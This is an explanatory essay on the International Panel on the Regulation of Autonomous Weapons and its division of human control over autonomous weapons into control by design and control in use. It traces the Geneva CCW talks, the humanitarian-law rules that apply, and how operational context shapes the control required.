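# iPRAW's concept of human control over autonomous weapons: control by design and control in use

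## The panel, the Geneva talks and the turn from autonomy to human control

The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW) was an independent group of experts that advised governments on rules for autonomous weapons, which are, roughly, weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. It worked alongside the United Nations talks on these weapons, which started informally in Geneva in 2014 and are still going on. Delegates at the early meetings spent much of their time on technology and the meaning of "autonomy". iPRAW came to think that states should instead start by describing the control people must keep over a weapon's use of force. It divided that control into what engineers build into a weapon (control by design) and what commanders and operators do with it in a particular operation (control in use).

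### The panel

iPRAW started work in March 2017 and meant to finish by the end of 2018. As the members explained in iPRAW's *Focus on Computational Methods in the Context of LAWS* (2017), they planned to meet seven times in Berlin, for two and a half days each time, and to publish reports between meetings. (LAWS, for lethal autonomous weapon systems, is the diplomats' term.) Two institutions organised the work at first: the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a Berlin research institute for foreign and security policy, and the Applied Physics Laboratory of Johns Hopkins University in the United States. The panel carried on well past its first deadline. In August 2021, when it published iPRAW's *Focus on National Regulations on LAWS and Military AI* (2021), it named SWP as its only organiser and gave June 2022 as its planned end.

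The German Federal Foreign Office funded the panel. The members wrote in their reports that their findings were not the official position of Germany or any other government, and that the panel had no official role in the UN talks. But when members presented their ideas on control at a side event in Geneva in April 2018, the German ambassador, Michael Biontino, closed the session with remarks very close to the panel's own position. According to Digital Watch's *The human role in LAWS* (2018), he warned that computation depends on the quality of its data and can fail, so targeting needs human judgement.

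iPRAW's membership is a better reason to treat it as more than a German project. Its members came from several countries and worked in natural science, engineering, law, ethics, political science and military operational analysis. For the 2021 report, Vadim Kozyulin covered Russia, Heigo Sato covered Japan and Binxin Zhang covered China, using public sources in each country's language. Members talked under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it, and tried to reach consensus on what they published. Outsiders therefore can't tell which members objected to particular statements.

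### The talks it tried to influence

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. The treaty is a framework, and its specific rules are in separate protocols. There are five so far, each covering a type of weapon and binding only the states that join it. After three years of informal meetings, the CCW's Fifth Review Conference set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to take over the subject, according to the *Final report* (2025) of the Meeting of the High Contracting Parties to the CCW. iPRAW wanted to inform the GGE, which first met in November 2017.

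Decisions in the CCW need consensus, so any one state can block them. On 29 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which needs only a majority, adopted a draft resolution calling on CCW states to move on to negotiating an instrument. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, as the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The United States and Russia were among the five states that voted against. Three weeks later, the CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva, where either of them could block a decision.

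That conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of 21 November 2026. It told the GGE to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes the drafting on the last night. At about two in the morning the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three both were gone. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group whose founder publicly criticised the outcome, but the result is not in dispute. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), also gives the verb "elaborate", a horizon of 2028 and no commitment to binding rules.

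The new mandate still goes further than the previous one. Under the 2023 mandate, the experts had to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument", as the GGE's chair recalled in a UN (2026) transcript. Now they have to write the instrument. They will meet for ten days a year and report to the CCW states in 2028. According to 日本時事新聞, the report must include a recommendation on legal form, including whether states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward in a release that Ziegler (2026) reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

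### Targeting, and the law that applies to it

Much of the Geneva debate uses a phrase from the ICRC, "critical functions". These are selecting a target and applying force to it, and the ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that does both without human intervention. iPRAW agreed with this as far as it went, but found "selecting" too coarse a word. To break it up, the panel borrowed the US military's dynamic targeting cycle, which has six steps:

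1. Find: search an area for anything that meets the commander's criteria.
2. Fix: locate and identify a possible target, and rank it against others.
3. Track: keep sensors on it.
4. Target: settle the desired effect and the weapon, check the legal limits and the no-strike list, and get approval.
5. Engage: strike.
6. Assess: look at the effect and decide whether to strike again.

Software can help with any of these steps, and people make important choices at each one. The last step matters because a soldier wounded by the first strike may no longer be a lawful target for a second, and the panel thought existing software would handle such a case badly. An error in fixing a target also carries over into tracking and approval, and the panel warned that several automated steps in a row could fail together in ways nobody had foreseen.

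The relevant law is international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict. Three of its rules come up constantly. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at combatants and military objectives. A soldier who puts up her hands to surrender is no longer a lawful target, even though she is still in uniform. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. For example, destroying a parked army lorry may be lawful on an empty road but unlawful next to a full bus. The rule of precautions in attack requires planners and operators to take steps to verify the target and spare civilians, such as calling off a strike if a family drives into the area. These rules are customary law, as iPRAW pointed out, so they apply even to states that have not ratified the treaties containing them.

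All three examples depend on facts that can change after a commander launches a weapon and before it strikes. This is why the panel shifted its attention from the machine to the people around it.

### Five reports and a conclusion

iPRAW started with technology and its military uses, the subject of its first report in August 2017. In its second, that November, it still called the definition of autonomous weapons a critical element of the Geneva debate and a major part of its own mission. The body of that report, though, dealt with the limits of the technology. The panel preferred the term "computational methods" to "artificial intelligence", which it thought suggested intention where there was only statistics. It stressed that a system trained on examples works only as well as those examples match the real world. For example, a network trained to classify North American birds will behave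 unpredictably when shown penguins in Antarctica. The panel also noted that commanders need a weapon to behave predictably, but an enemy who can predict its behaviour can fool it.

From this the panel drew advice that already contained the later distinction between control by design and control in use. It said regulators should consider how to build human control into the design. They should also require commanders to think ahead about what they are committing the system to do, set limits on the system and the mission, and oversee the mission while it runs.

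In its third report, *Focus on the Human-Machine Relations in LAWS* (March 2018), iPRAW found that human control, together with the machine's dependence on humans, should be the main feature of the human-machine relationship in carrying out the targeting cycle. The operator must have enough control for the outcome to reflect her intention, because legal accountability and ethical responsibility for the outcome both depend on this.

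This argument differs in kind from the 2017 one, and I think few in the panel's early work are stronger.

The earlier argument relied on the limits of software, so it weakens as software improves. But someone has to be accountable for an attack no matter how well the weapon recognises a tank.

iPRAW published two more reports in 2018. Its *Focus on Ethical Implications for a Regulation of LAWS* (2018) examined how ethics bears on the principle of human control. The panel later summarised an argument by Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, that killing in war must not be arbitrary, so whoever kills must have reasons, and that it is doubtful whether a calculation over sensor data counts as having reasons. iPRAW's *Concluding Report* (2018), published in December, collected the recommendations to CCW states. The panel then got its extension and returned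 to the concept of human control. In *Focus on Human Control*, published in August 2019, iPRAW (2019) tied human control to the requirements of IHL and to the legal notion of an "attack", and examined how the circumstances of an operation affect that control.

### Why not define autonomy?

At the April 2018 side event, Ian McLeod presented the panel's third report and argued that autonomy belongs to functions, such as navigation or target recognition, and that calling a whole weapon "autonomous" only causes confusion. His colleague Marcel Dickow added that, technically, a machine switches between manual and fully automated modes rather than moving along a scale of autonomy. Neither account gives diplomats a clear way to separate autonomous weapons from other weapons.

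In a 2019 statement to the GGE, iPRAW went further and said that attempts to separate automation from autonomy risked becoming a distraction. It compared two weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. The first shoots down incoming munitions, and the second also fires back at the place they came from. Because both weapons perform the same function, no definition of autonomy will separate them. The panel thought good design and continued supervision after activation could provide meaningful human control over the interception, but the counterattack requires somebody to understand the situation at the source of the fire and make a legal judgement before the weapon shoots.

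The example does not quite prove that definitions are useless, because drafters could classify weapons by target without mentioning control, separating those that fire at munitions in the air from those that fire at places where people may be. But they would still need a rule about control for the second group, specifying what a commander must do before firing.

iPRAW did not manage without a definition either. In 2021 iPRAW described autonomous weapons as those "without sufficient human control over the selection and engagement of targets". This puts the whole weight on "sufficient", and it has an odd consequence: the same piece of hardware may count as an autonomous weapon in one operation and not in another. For a panel that cared about use, this was acceptable. It is harder on anyone who wants to ban a product.

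States have since partly gone the other way. In September 2026 the GGE agreed on what Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) called the basic elements for defining these weapons and their use. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, the text defines the weapons by function, covering those that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, but excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. The boundary therefore still depends on a human decision, and the GGE also added measures on human command.

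### Why national reviews are not enough

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. In its 2019 statement, iPRAW held that these reviews alone were not sufficient, because the ethical, legal and political questions about autonomous weapons were too wide-ranging for them.

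iPRAW's survey of five cases two years later gives that claim some support, as it found that states review weapons very differently. Germany set up a formal procedure in 2015 and 2016. China is a party to the protocol, but its known testing rules contain no reference to Article 36, though some of its regulations are secret. The United States never ratified the protocol and reviews weapons under its own military directives. German and American reviewers consider only a weapon's intended and usual uses. The panel also cited a study for the US Congress which found that methods for testing AI were nowhere near able to ensure safe performance, and urged states to examine training data as well as software.

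Better testing would help with some of this, but not with the counterattacking weapon, because a reviewer in a ministry cannot know who will be near the enemy's launcher when the weapon strikes. The panel wanted states to keep reviewing weapons and to share their methods, but it asked the GGE to concentrate on describing the minimum requirements for human control.

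## The two kinds of control and what each requires

iPRAW's minimum requirements come down to two: somebody must understand the situation in which the weapon is operating, and somebody must be able to intervene. Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs (2021), in *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle*, explained that the weapon's design has to provide for both, and that its users have to be able to meet both during the operation. All three authors had leading roles in the panel's work, so their summary carries some weight. It produces a grid with four cells:

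| | Control by design | Control in use |
|---|---|---|
| **Situational understanding** | The interface shows what the weapon is doing and why | The operator keeps track of the surroundings and of the weapon |
| **Intervention** | The weapon has controls that work, and it stops using force when something fails | The operator or commander has the time and authority to start, change or stop an attack |

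### Situational understanding

In its 2019 statement to the GGE, iPRAW said that the operator has to be aware of both the environment and the weapon during the operation. Conditions in the environment may change, as when civilians walk into the area or a combatant surrenders or collapses from a wound. The weapon may also malfunction or be hacked by an enemy, which even a clear view of the area may not reveal, and the operator needs to discover this before the result is catastrophic.

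The operator does not have to understand the software, but the design and the interface must let her understand why the weapon produced a particular result. If a screen shows only "tank, 94 per cent", she can either believe it or not. If it also outlines the shape that the software identified as a gun barrel, she may notice that the shape is a drainpipe on the roof of a lorry.

This condition is harder for engineers to meet than it seems. In *Preventive regulation of autonomous weapon systems*, Dahlmann and Dickow (2019) doubted that people can really follow how algorithms produce the options they present. Taken literally, iPRAW's condition would exclude any target-recognition software whose results nobody can explain, however accurate it is. The panel did not tell the GGE how good an explanation has to be, and a manufacturer could probably satisfy a weak version of the rule by drawing a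 coloured box around the target.

Control in use places duties on people. According to Digital Watch, Marcel Dickow described it at the April 2018 side event in Geneva as a matter of procedural requirements. Training is an obvious example. Dahlmann and Dickow expected unmanned systems to send operators an overwhelming amount of information, and thought soldiers would need preparation for it. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* likewise bases control first of all on knowledge of the weapon.

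Another duty is to apply that knowledge to the attack at hand. According to a 2018 American account quoted in iPRAW's survey of national rules, a commander who authorises force relies on her understanding of the tactical situation, what tests and experience have shown about the weapon, and the established tactics for using it. She can learn about the weapon months ahead, but not about the tactical situation.

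Some states had argued in Geneva that more human control could make targeting less precise. iPRAW answered that precision means a weapon's ability to hit a target that somebody has already defined, and it asked states for examples in which autonomy had made the *selection* of targets more precise. But the panel also thought that new technology often gives operators more frequent updates and lets them intervene sooner, so a weapon with autonomous functions may be easier to control than an older one without them.

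### Intervention and failure modes

An intervention is a human action that starts, changes or stops the weapon's use of force. In 2018, Dickow said that people should be able to step in and take back control at all times. But according to Digital Watch's report of the same talk, he also described a range of arrangements. At one end, an operator frequently updates her understanding and has to act before any attack can begin. At the other end, she has no immediate understanding and no immediate way to intervene. This last arrangement is hard to reconcile with the panel's own requirement that people always be able to intervene. The 2021 summary by Dahlmann and colleagues is firmer, since it treats the ability to intervene as part of the minimum.

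A stop button alone doesn't provide that ability. The ICRC (2019) pointed out that a supervisor also needs enough time to use it, and a working communication link if she is not next to the weapon. Engineers can build the link, but the time she has depends both on how fast they make the weapon's decisions and on how much other work the commander gives her.

iPRAW was most specific about failure modes, the ways in which a weapon behaves when something goes wrong. At every stage of the targeting cycle they should leave the operator enough time and information to understand what has happened. The weapon should also make clear what it demands of her, and it should stop using force immediately. Say a drone loses its main camera while it is tracking a vehicle. With a good failure mode it breaks off the attack, displays the last clear picture and asks the operator to identify the vehicle again. With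 a bad one it flashes a fault code and carries on.

An immediate halt is a sensible default for a drone that hunts vehicles. It is a worse one for a ship's defences, because the crew may die if the guns stop firing at an incoming missile, and iPRAW's statement made no exception for such cases. A more basic problem is that a failure mode starts only when something detects the failure. Software that mistakes a school bus for an armoured vehicle may register no fault, so a person has to notice the mistake.

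The person who understands the situation may not be the person who can stop the attack. iPRAW usually wrote of a single operator or commander, but told the GGE that its concept worked just as well when several people share authority. This seems optimistic. If an analyst in one building sees children near the target and the officer who can abort the attack is in another, the team has both the understanding and the power to intervene, but no single member does. Dahlmann and Dickow warned that responsibilities may become unclear when one part of a networked system selects targets and another strikes them. iPRAW's demand for a clear indication of responsibilities would help, provided that the analyst can alert the officer before the weapon reaches the target.

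### An invented example

Imagine two army posts that supervise armed drones searching a road for enemy armoured vehicles. At both posts, a drone that finds a possible target must get the operator's approval before it attacks.

The first post has an excellent interface. It shows which features the software relied on, marks any people nearby and has a stop button that works at once. But one operator is supervising twelve drones near the end of a night shift. Each drone sends her an alert every two minutes on average, so she gets about six a minute. Checking one properly takes her thirty seconds, so she can check only two of the six and approves the other four with barely a glance.

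At the second post, a rested, well-trained operator supervises a single drone. His screen shows a label, a percentage and a still picture that updates every forty seconds. He sees an armoured vehicle alone on the road and approves the attack. Five seconds after the drone took that picture, a bus pulled up beside the vehicle. The drone fires fifteen seconds later, before the operator receives the next picture, so he sees only the wreckage.

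A better screen would do little for the first operator. She needs fewer drones, which only her commander can arrange. Armed forces could instead give her software that filters the alerts. Dahlmann and Dickow said that armed forces already deal with overload this way, but doubted that people keep much control if they can't control what the filter lets through. Another year of training would not help the second operator see the bus.

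Each kind of control can make up for some of what the other lacks, but with some loss of military usefulness. The commander of the second post could keep the drone away from roads with civilian traffic, and engineers could make the drones at the first post wait in a queue until the operator has had thirty seconds for each alert. The queue would give the operator time to look at each alert, but it wouldn't ensure that she does.

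### Where the distinction came from

The distinction is older than *Focus on Human Control*, iPRAW's main treatment of the subject. Dickow defined both terms at the side event on 9 April 2018. The panel's third report, published less than two weeks earlier, is the most likely source.

By the following spring, the terms were in general use in Geneva. On 26 March 2019, Peter Asaro spoke to the GGE for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. ICRAC (2019) welcomed "the suggestion of the IPRAW report" to separate control by design from control in use, but did not specify which report. The same day, Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 said that other delegations had used both terms that morning. Article 36 (2019) described control by design as concerning how a system functions "in the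 abstract".

ICRAC endorsed iPRAW's idea, though not entirely as an outsider, since the political scientist Frank Sauer belonged to both groups, according to his author's note in *Stepping back from the brink*. ICRAC also assigned each kind of control to a different body of law. The rules on targeting govern what an operator must do, and the rules on weapons govern what engineers may build.

ICRAC also made the design requirement much stricter. iPRAW asked for weapons that allow people to understand and intervene, whereas ICRAC wanted weapons that can't operate without meaningful human control, like a lawnmower that cuts out when the user lets go of the handle. It thought weapons should be illegal if their design prevents anyone from sufficiently controlling them. The stricter rule relies less on the good behaviour of armies, but users can still get around such safeguards, as people do when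 they tie down a lawnmower's handle. Requiring a drone to wait for approval also doesn't ensure that the person who gives it has thought about the target.

### From a concept to rules

iPRAW's *Building Blocks for a Regulation of LAWS and Human Control* (2021) turns the concept into updated recommendations to the GGE on what states should put in a regulation. The first of its three parts covers the problems that a regulation should address, the second puts the human element at the core of any regulation, and the third covers the elements of the framework.

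A rule on design and a rule on use bind different people, and the American military already has one of each. A Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons, which iPRAW described in its survey of national rules that August, requires designers to enable commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires anyone who authorises or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The second rule is vaguer and does not specify, for example, how many drones one person may supervise.

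The European Union had acted mainly on the design side. Its defence fund supports the development of products only if they ensure human control over the critical functions. Dahlmann and colleagues reported that a group of states including Germany, Brazil and Mexico also wanted developers to lay the foundations for human control. iPRAW found few rules that dealt directly with deployment across the five cases in its survey, and little public information about rules of engagement. This imbalance is understandable, because officials can inspect a weapon before they buy it and can withhold the money, but it is much harder to check from outside how the weapon is used. The more developed rules therefore cover only the design half of the grid.

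### Can software written in advance do the job?

The main objection to requiring both kinds of control is that people have already exercised judgement by the time the weapon is in the air. They wrote its software, decided what it may attack and chose where to send it. On this view, a weapon that carries out those decisions as intended is under human control.

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that no rule of IHL requires a weapon to distinguish soldiers from civilians or to weigh proportionality. The law, on this account, concerns the effects of a decision to attack, and a human must judge the circumstances in which to let a particular weapon operate. If a state follows steps like NATO's when it plans an attack, it may in many situations lawfully use weapons that carry out targeting tasks without direct human input. The American position is compatible with this. In *Human-Machine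 Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, the United States (2018) said the key issue was whether machines help carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. In *Agenda item 5(a)*, the United States (2020) told the GGE that IHL does not require "human control" as such.

More recent work also counts designers among those who exercise control. An article in Just Security treats human control as a series of judgements that developers, commanders and operators make over a weapon's whole life. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe similarly called for control at every stage of the life cycle, including development. Separating commanders from operators improves on iPRAW's grid, which puts both under "use". In the invented example, the tired operator had no say in how many drones she got. But a life-cycle account can mislead if it encourages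 people to think that enough care during development could compensate for poor understanding at the moment of attack. iPRAW's scheme doesn't allow that, because it requires understanding and intervention in both design and use.

The objection also confuses two groups of people who know very different things. A programmer working years before the attack can write an instruction not to fire at people who are surrendering, but she can't judge whether a particular man with one arm in the air is surrendering or waving to a friend. Proportionality is even harder for her to judge, because the military value of destroying a bridge depends on who needs to cross it that day. Dahlmann and Dickow accepted that software might apply such rules in simple surroundings with no people present. They added that the surroundings or an enemy's tactics may change, and that the legal duty stays with the human in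 any case.

States seem to agree that IHL lets people use autonomous functions to support, inform and implement parts of their legal judgements, according to SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute. It also seems widely agreed that there is a limit. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, derives this limit from people's existing obligations. The law does not fix any degree of human intervention, but people must be able to intervene enough to meet whatever obligations they normally bear in the operation. So if a commander has a duty to call off an attack when she learns that the target is civilian, she cannot fulfil it with a weapon that she can neither follow nor recall. This answers the American point without denying it, because control can be necessary for obeying the law even if the text of the law does not mention it.

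Commanders who set limits in advance are a harder case than programmers, because they know the place, the enemy and the purpose of the attack. Deciding where and when to use a weapon is already control in use, so their case is not strictly an objection to iPRAW. The dispute is over whether that decision is enough. Dahlmann and Dickow thought that people can make some of the legal judgements before an attack but must make others in the actual situation. ICRAC wanted clear judgements about the validity of every attack at the time of that attack.

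A routine bombing mission shows how difficult it is to draw the line. Merel Ekelhof, on an ICRC blog (2018), describes an F-16 sent to hit a military compound with satellite-guided bombs. Planners have picked the target beforehand, but soldiers, the enemy and others keep changing the surroundings, so the crew still has to use judgement during the mission as it works through the dynamic targeting cycle. Once the bomb is falling, nobody can reconsider much, yet few people think that this alone makes bombing unlawful. A gap of some seconds between the last human judgement and the explosion is evidently tolerable, but if a weapon searches a district on its own for three days, the facts behind that judgement have far more time to change.

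## How operational context and target selection change the control required

How long a weapon can safely act on an earlier human decision depends on what it attacks and where. For example, the two defensive weapons that iPRAW described to the GGE in 2019 perform the same function but need different control.

### One function, two kinds of control

Suppose each of iPRAW's two weapons guards an army camp under mortar fire. The interceptor shoots down the shells. Its engineers can describe the target in advance, since few other things near a camp are that small, move that fast and follow that arc. Nobody is aboard a mortar shell, and it can't surrender. The operator decides when the weapon may fire on its own and keeps watching in case it malfunctions or a friendly helicopter takes off. A similar weapon, the American Phalanx gun that protects ships, entered service in 1980. According to Sari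 (2026), it runs the whole engagement, from searching for targets to checking the result, without operator input.

The counterattacking weapon also traces the shell back along its path and fires at the launch point. The radar track gives the coordinates of that point but does not show what is there. It may be a mortar in an empty field, a mortar on the roof of a block of flats, or only the flats if the crew has already left, as mortar crews often do after a few rounds. The legality of the strike depends on which it is, and no engineer could have known that when building the weapon. iPRAW therefore wanted a human judgement before this weapon fires.

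Sending a drone to look takes time, and the attack fails if the mortar crew leaves before the shell arrives. A commander can save some of that time by marking schools and hospitals on a map beforehand, but the map won't show families who have since moved into a warehouse.

The control a weapon requires depends on its surroundings as well as on the type of target. Sauer comes close to explaining the difference by target type alone. He thinks the crux is which targets a weapon attacks, and that it hardly matters whether people call the weapon automatic or autonomous. Dahlmann and colleagues considered MANTIS, a German gun system that protects bases against rockets and shells. It fits the ICRC's functional definition of an autonomous weapon, yet they thought that in many contexts it would be under sufficient human control even in the mode without human intervention. That judgment doesn't cover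 every context, and the location matters even when the target is the same, because an interception over a city drops debris on streets rather than on the sand around a desert camp.

Interception systems can also misidentify targets. In March 2003 the crew of an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen, after the system classified it as an incoming missile. Even in interception, the supervisor has to be able to question the system's classification of a target.

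### What shifts the burden between design and use

Dahlmann and colleagues divided the operational context into the parameters of the attack, such as the target and the time frame, the target's surroundings, and the interaction between people and machine. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2022) found that a very similar list had become widely accepted in the Geneva debate. These parts of the context depend on each other. If an attack might harm civilians and the weapon operates for days over a large area, Dahlmann and colleagues wanted people to follow the attack closely enough to react to surprises and revise their legal judgements. They thought a weapon that stops missiles over the open sea needs looser supervision than one that stops combatants from crossing a land border. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) developed a similar idea into a scheme of graded control.

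The human control an operation requires depends on the type of target, the presence of civilians, and the operation's area, duration, communications and pace.

The type of target largely determines how much engineers can settle in advance. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) separates things that are military by nature, such as missiles, military radars and warships, from things that become military through their purpose or use. Engineers can program a weapon with the profile of a warship. But a farmhouse is a target only while soldiers are using it, and it may look the same from the air an hour after they leave, so the person using the weapon has to judge whether it is still a target. That judgment is harder when the targets are people, because their legal protection can change just before a strike.

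The user has more to do when civilians are present, even if the target is certain. Sauer compares a frigate with a tank. He counts the frigate's defences as under human control because they fire only at anti-ship missiles, run on their own for short periods and have open sea around them. For a tank with an AI-assisted gun fighting in a town, he wants a person with enough awareness of the situation to trigger each shell.

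A commander's knowledge at launch is less useful when the weapon covers a larger area or operates for longer. Sending it for an hour over a ridge that her scouts watched that morning is much safer than sending it for three days over a valley nobody has visited. She can compensate by checking on the weapon more often, and engineers can add a timer that ends the mission unless she renews it.

An operator needs a communications link to monitor the weapon or stop it. If the enemy jams the link, the weapon's behavior depends on its design and on the limits her commander set beforehand. Dahlmann and Dickow noted that a remotely controlled system usually aborts its mission when the link fails, which can cause delays and endanger friendly soldiers. Armed forces value autonomy partly because an autonomous weapon can continue its mission without a link. By iPRAW's minimum requirements for human control,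 however, an operator without a link has lost both her understanding of the situation and her ability to intervene.

When events move fast, more of the control also has to come from design. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have less than a minute, too little to judge each missile properly, so their main decision is when to switch on the automatic mode. In other cases, a commander's own side sets the pace. She can take as long as she likes over a parked lorry, so if her software sends the operator six alerts a minute, her own side has chosen that speed. Dahlmann and Dickow expected the choice of pace to get harder, because once one side has weapons that react faster than people, its opponents will feel that they need them too.

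### What counts as one attack?

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to each "attack", so it matters how much fighting that word covers. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", which includes counterattacks by defensive weapons. But the definition does not set the scale of a single attack. If a weapon patrols for three days and destroys eight vehicles, it is unclear whether that is one attack or eight. iPRAW's *Focus on Human Control* examines the link between human decisions and the legal concept of an attack.

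Whether each strike counts as a separate attack can change the result of a proportionality judgement. Suppose that seven of a patrol's eight vehicles stand alone and the eighth stands beside a full school. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander must weigh the expected harm to the children against the advantage of destroying one vehicle, and the strike beside the school is almost certainly unlawful. If the strikes on the whole patrol are one attack, she weighs the same harm against the advantage of destroying eight vehicles, and it may no longer seem excessive. She also makes that judgement only once, at launch, before anybody knows where the vehicles will be.

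In its 2016 paper *Key elements of meaningful human control*, the campaign group Article 36 warned that reading "an attack" more and more broadly could dilute human legal judgement until it means nothing. The group therefore wanted states to read IHL as requiring human judgement and control over individual attacks, and to recognise that this control must be substantial.

Existing law rules out the crudest version of the broad reading. Article 51 of the protocol forbids a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single one. But Germany and the United Kingdom both declared on ratifying the protocol that they would judge the military advantage from an attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. An attack can evidently have parts, but these texts were not written with a three-day robotic patrol in mind.

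A related dispute concerns how detailed the human decision must be. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, argues that a human still decides to launch the attack even if she makes only a broad, "policy-like" decision and leaves the choice of individual targets to software. By contrast, Asaro (2019), on behalf of ICRAC, demanded human judgement at the time of every attack.

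The ICRC's 2026 paper accepts that people may have to judge in advance, but sets a very demanding standard for doing so. A user who doesn't know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where, must ensure that every possible strike will be lawful over the whole area and period, allowing for changes she could reasonably foresee. It therefore matters much less whether the patrol counts as one attack or eight, because she must be able to answer for the strike beside the school either way. Hardly anyone could honestly do so for a three-day patrol over a town, so she would have to shorten the patrol or move it somewhere empty.

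iPRAW's statement to the GGE contained no maximum interval between decision and strike, which leaves the interval to the context.

### Hitting a target and choosing it

If a mortar leaves a minute before a weapon returns fire, the shell may land within a metre of the mortar's last position and kill a family. In iPRAW's terms, the shot would be precise but the target selection would be mistaken.

Sauer reports that supporters expect autonomy to improve selection too, because machines feel no fear or desire for revenge and, with no instinct to protect themselves, can hold their fire for longer. Supporters also argue that, as the technology improves, machines may distinguish civilians from combatants better than soldiers do. This may well be true for some targets, but good results in one place don't guarantee good results in another, even if the software makes errors at the same rate in both.

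Suppose a weapon's software recognises 19 out of every 20 military lorries and mistakes one civilian lorry in 20 for a military one. On a desert road with 20 lorries of each kind, it will on average select 19 military lorries and one civilian lorry. In a port with 20 military lorries and 380 civilian ones, it will on average select 19 of each, so half of its targets will be civilian, even though the missile is equally precise in both places. Better software would make fewer mistakes, but at any given error rate it would still misidentify 19 times as many civilian lorries in the port as on the road.

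An attack may also be wrong even if the weapon identifies its target correctly. Israel's Harpy waits in the air for a radar signal and then attacks the source without human supervision. The signal may be excellent evidence of an enemy radar, but it doesn't show whether there is a clinic next door.

### Boxed autonomy

A commander who can't improve an autonomous weapon's software can still send the weapon to a desert road and keep it out of a port. iPRAW called limits on a weapon in time and space "boxed autonomy". It told the GGE that these limits may help a commander or operator contain harmful effects but do not make the system itself more predictable, because predictability is a technical feature.

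In the desert the software still misidentifies one civilian lorry in 20, and nobody can predict which one. The box only reduces the number of civilian lorries that the software could misidentify, so a manufacturer can't use a tight box as proof that the weapon is reliable. If nobody knows how a weapon will behave inside its box, the commander needs a box that contains nothing the weapon must not hit.

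iPRAW did put the point a little too strongly. Software that its engineers tested in clear summer weather may make many more errors in snow, so a commander who keeps it to the tested conditions can predict its behaviour better, although the system is the same. Context affects the debate about prohibitions in a similar way. SIPRI reported that it was still contested whether unpredictability can be a reason to ban a weapon's design, since several states argued that the assessment often depends on context.

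Refugees can still walk into an area to which an autonomous weapon has been confined. Armed forces sometimes put up physical barriers to keep civilians out while such a weapon is active, according to the ICRC, and most of today's autonomous weapons operate only where there are no civilians or where such measures exclude them.

Diplomats have taken up the idea of the box. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) explains that the draft the GGE was discussing in March 2026 included limiting a weapon to a defined perimeter and restricting its use to military objects.

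### Is the standard too vague to enforce?

If the control required depends on the context, a commander can answer almost any complaint by pointing to the context. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* found that a lack of clarity had made "meaningful human control" less useful to lawmakers, and iPRAW's concept is open to the same criticism. Dahlmann and colleagues admitted that no definition suits every scenario. They suggested a general binding rule, with the details about context set out in non-binding documents such as collections of best practice.

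iPRAW's answer was that states can still describe minimum requirements. Sauer explains how a minimum can coexist with a standard that varies: control by design needs a minimum standard of interaction between human and machine, while people implement control in use case by case. For design, this is convincing. An inspector can check whether a weapon stops firing when its camera fails, or whether the stop button works, without knowing where an army will use it.

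A minimum requirement works less well for control in use. Every operator must understand the situation, but iPRAW told the GGE that the quality and quantity of this understanding may vary even within a given system. The minimum therefore requires some understanding without specifying how much.

A vague rule can still be law. The proportionality rule, for example, depends on the word "excessive", and armed forces train officers and lawyers to apply it. But courts have convicted very few people for disproportionate attacks. The comparison is therefore good evidence that states could adopt a context-dependent standard, but it gives little reason to think anybody would enforce it.

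Dahlmann and colleagues' plan has the same weakness, because it would put the details that would restrain a commander most, such as how many hours a weapon may search, in non-binding documents. iPRAW warned in 2021 that practice could diverge because there were so few national rules on deployment.

States could put some of these details into the binding rule. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) combines bans on certain technologies with duties on how people use the permitted ones, and aims to give states concrete questions about where to set the boundaries. If a treaty required an operator to renew a weapon's permission to search once an hour, investigators could check compliance from the weapon's log. But an hour might be needlessly strict far out at sea and much too long in a town. Fixed numbers are easier to enforce because they don't vary with circumstances, but iPRAW wanted regulation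 to take account of those circumstances. Fixed numbers therefore work best as outer limits, with a duty to use judgement within them.

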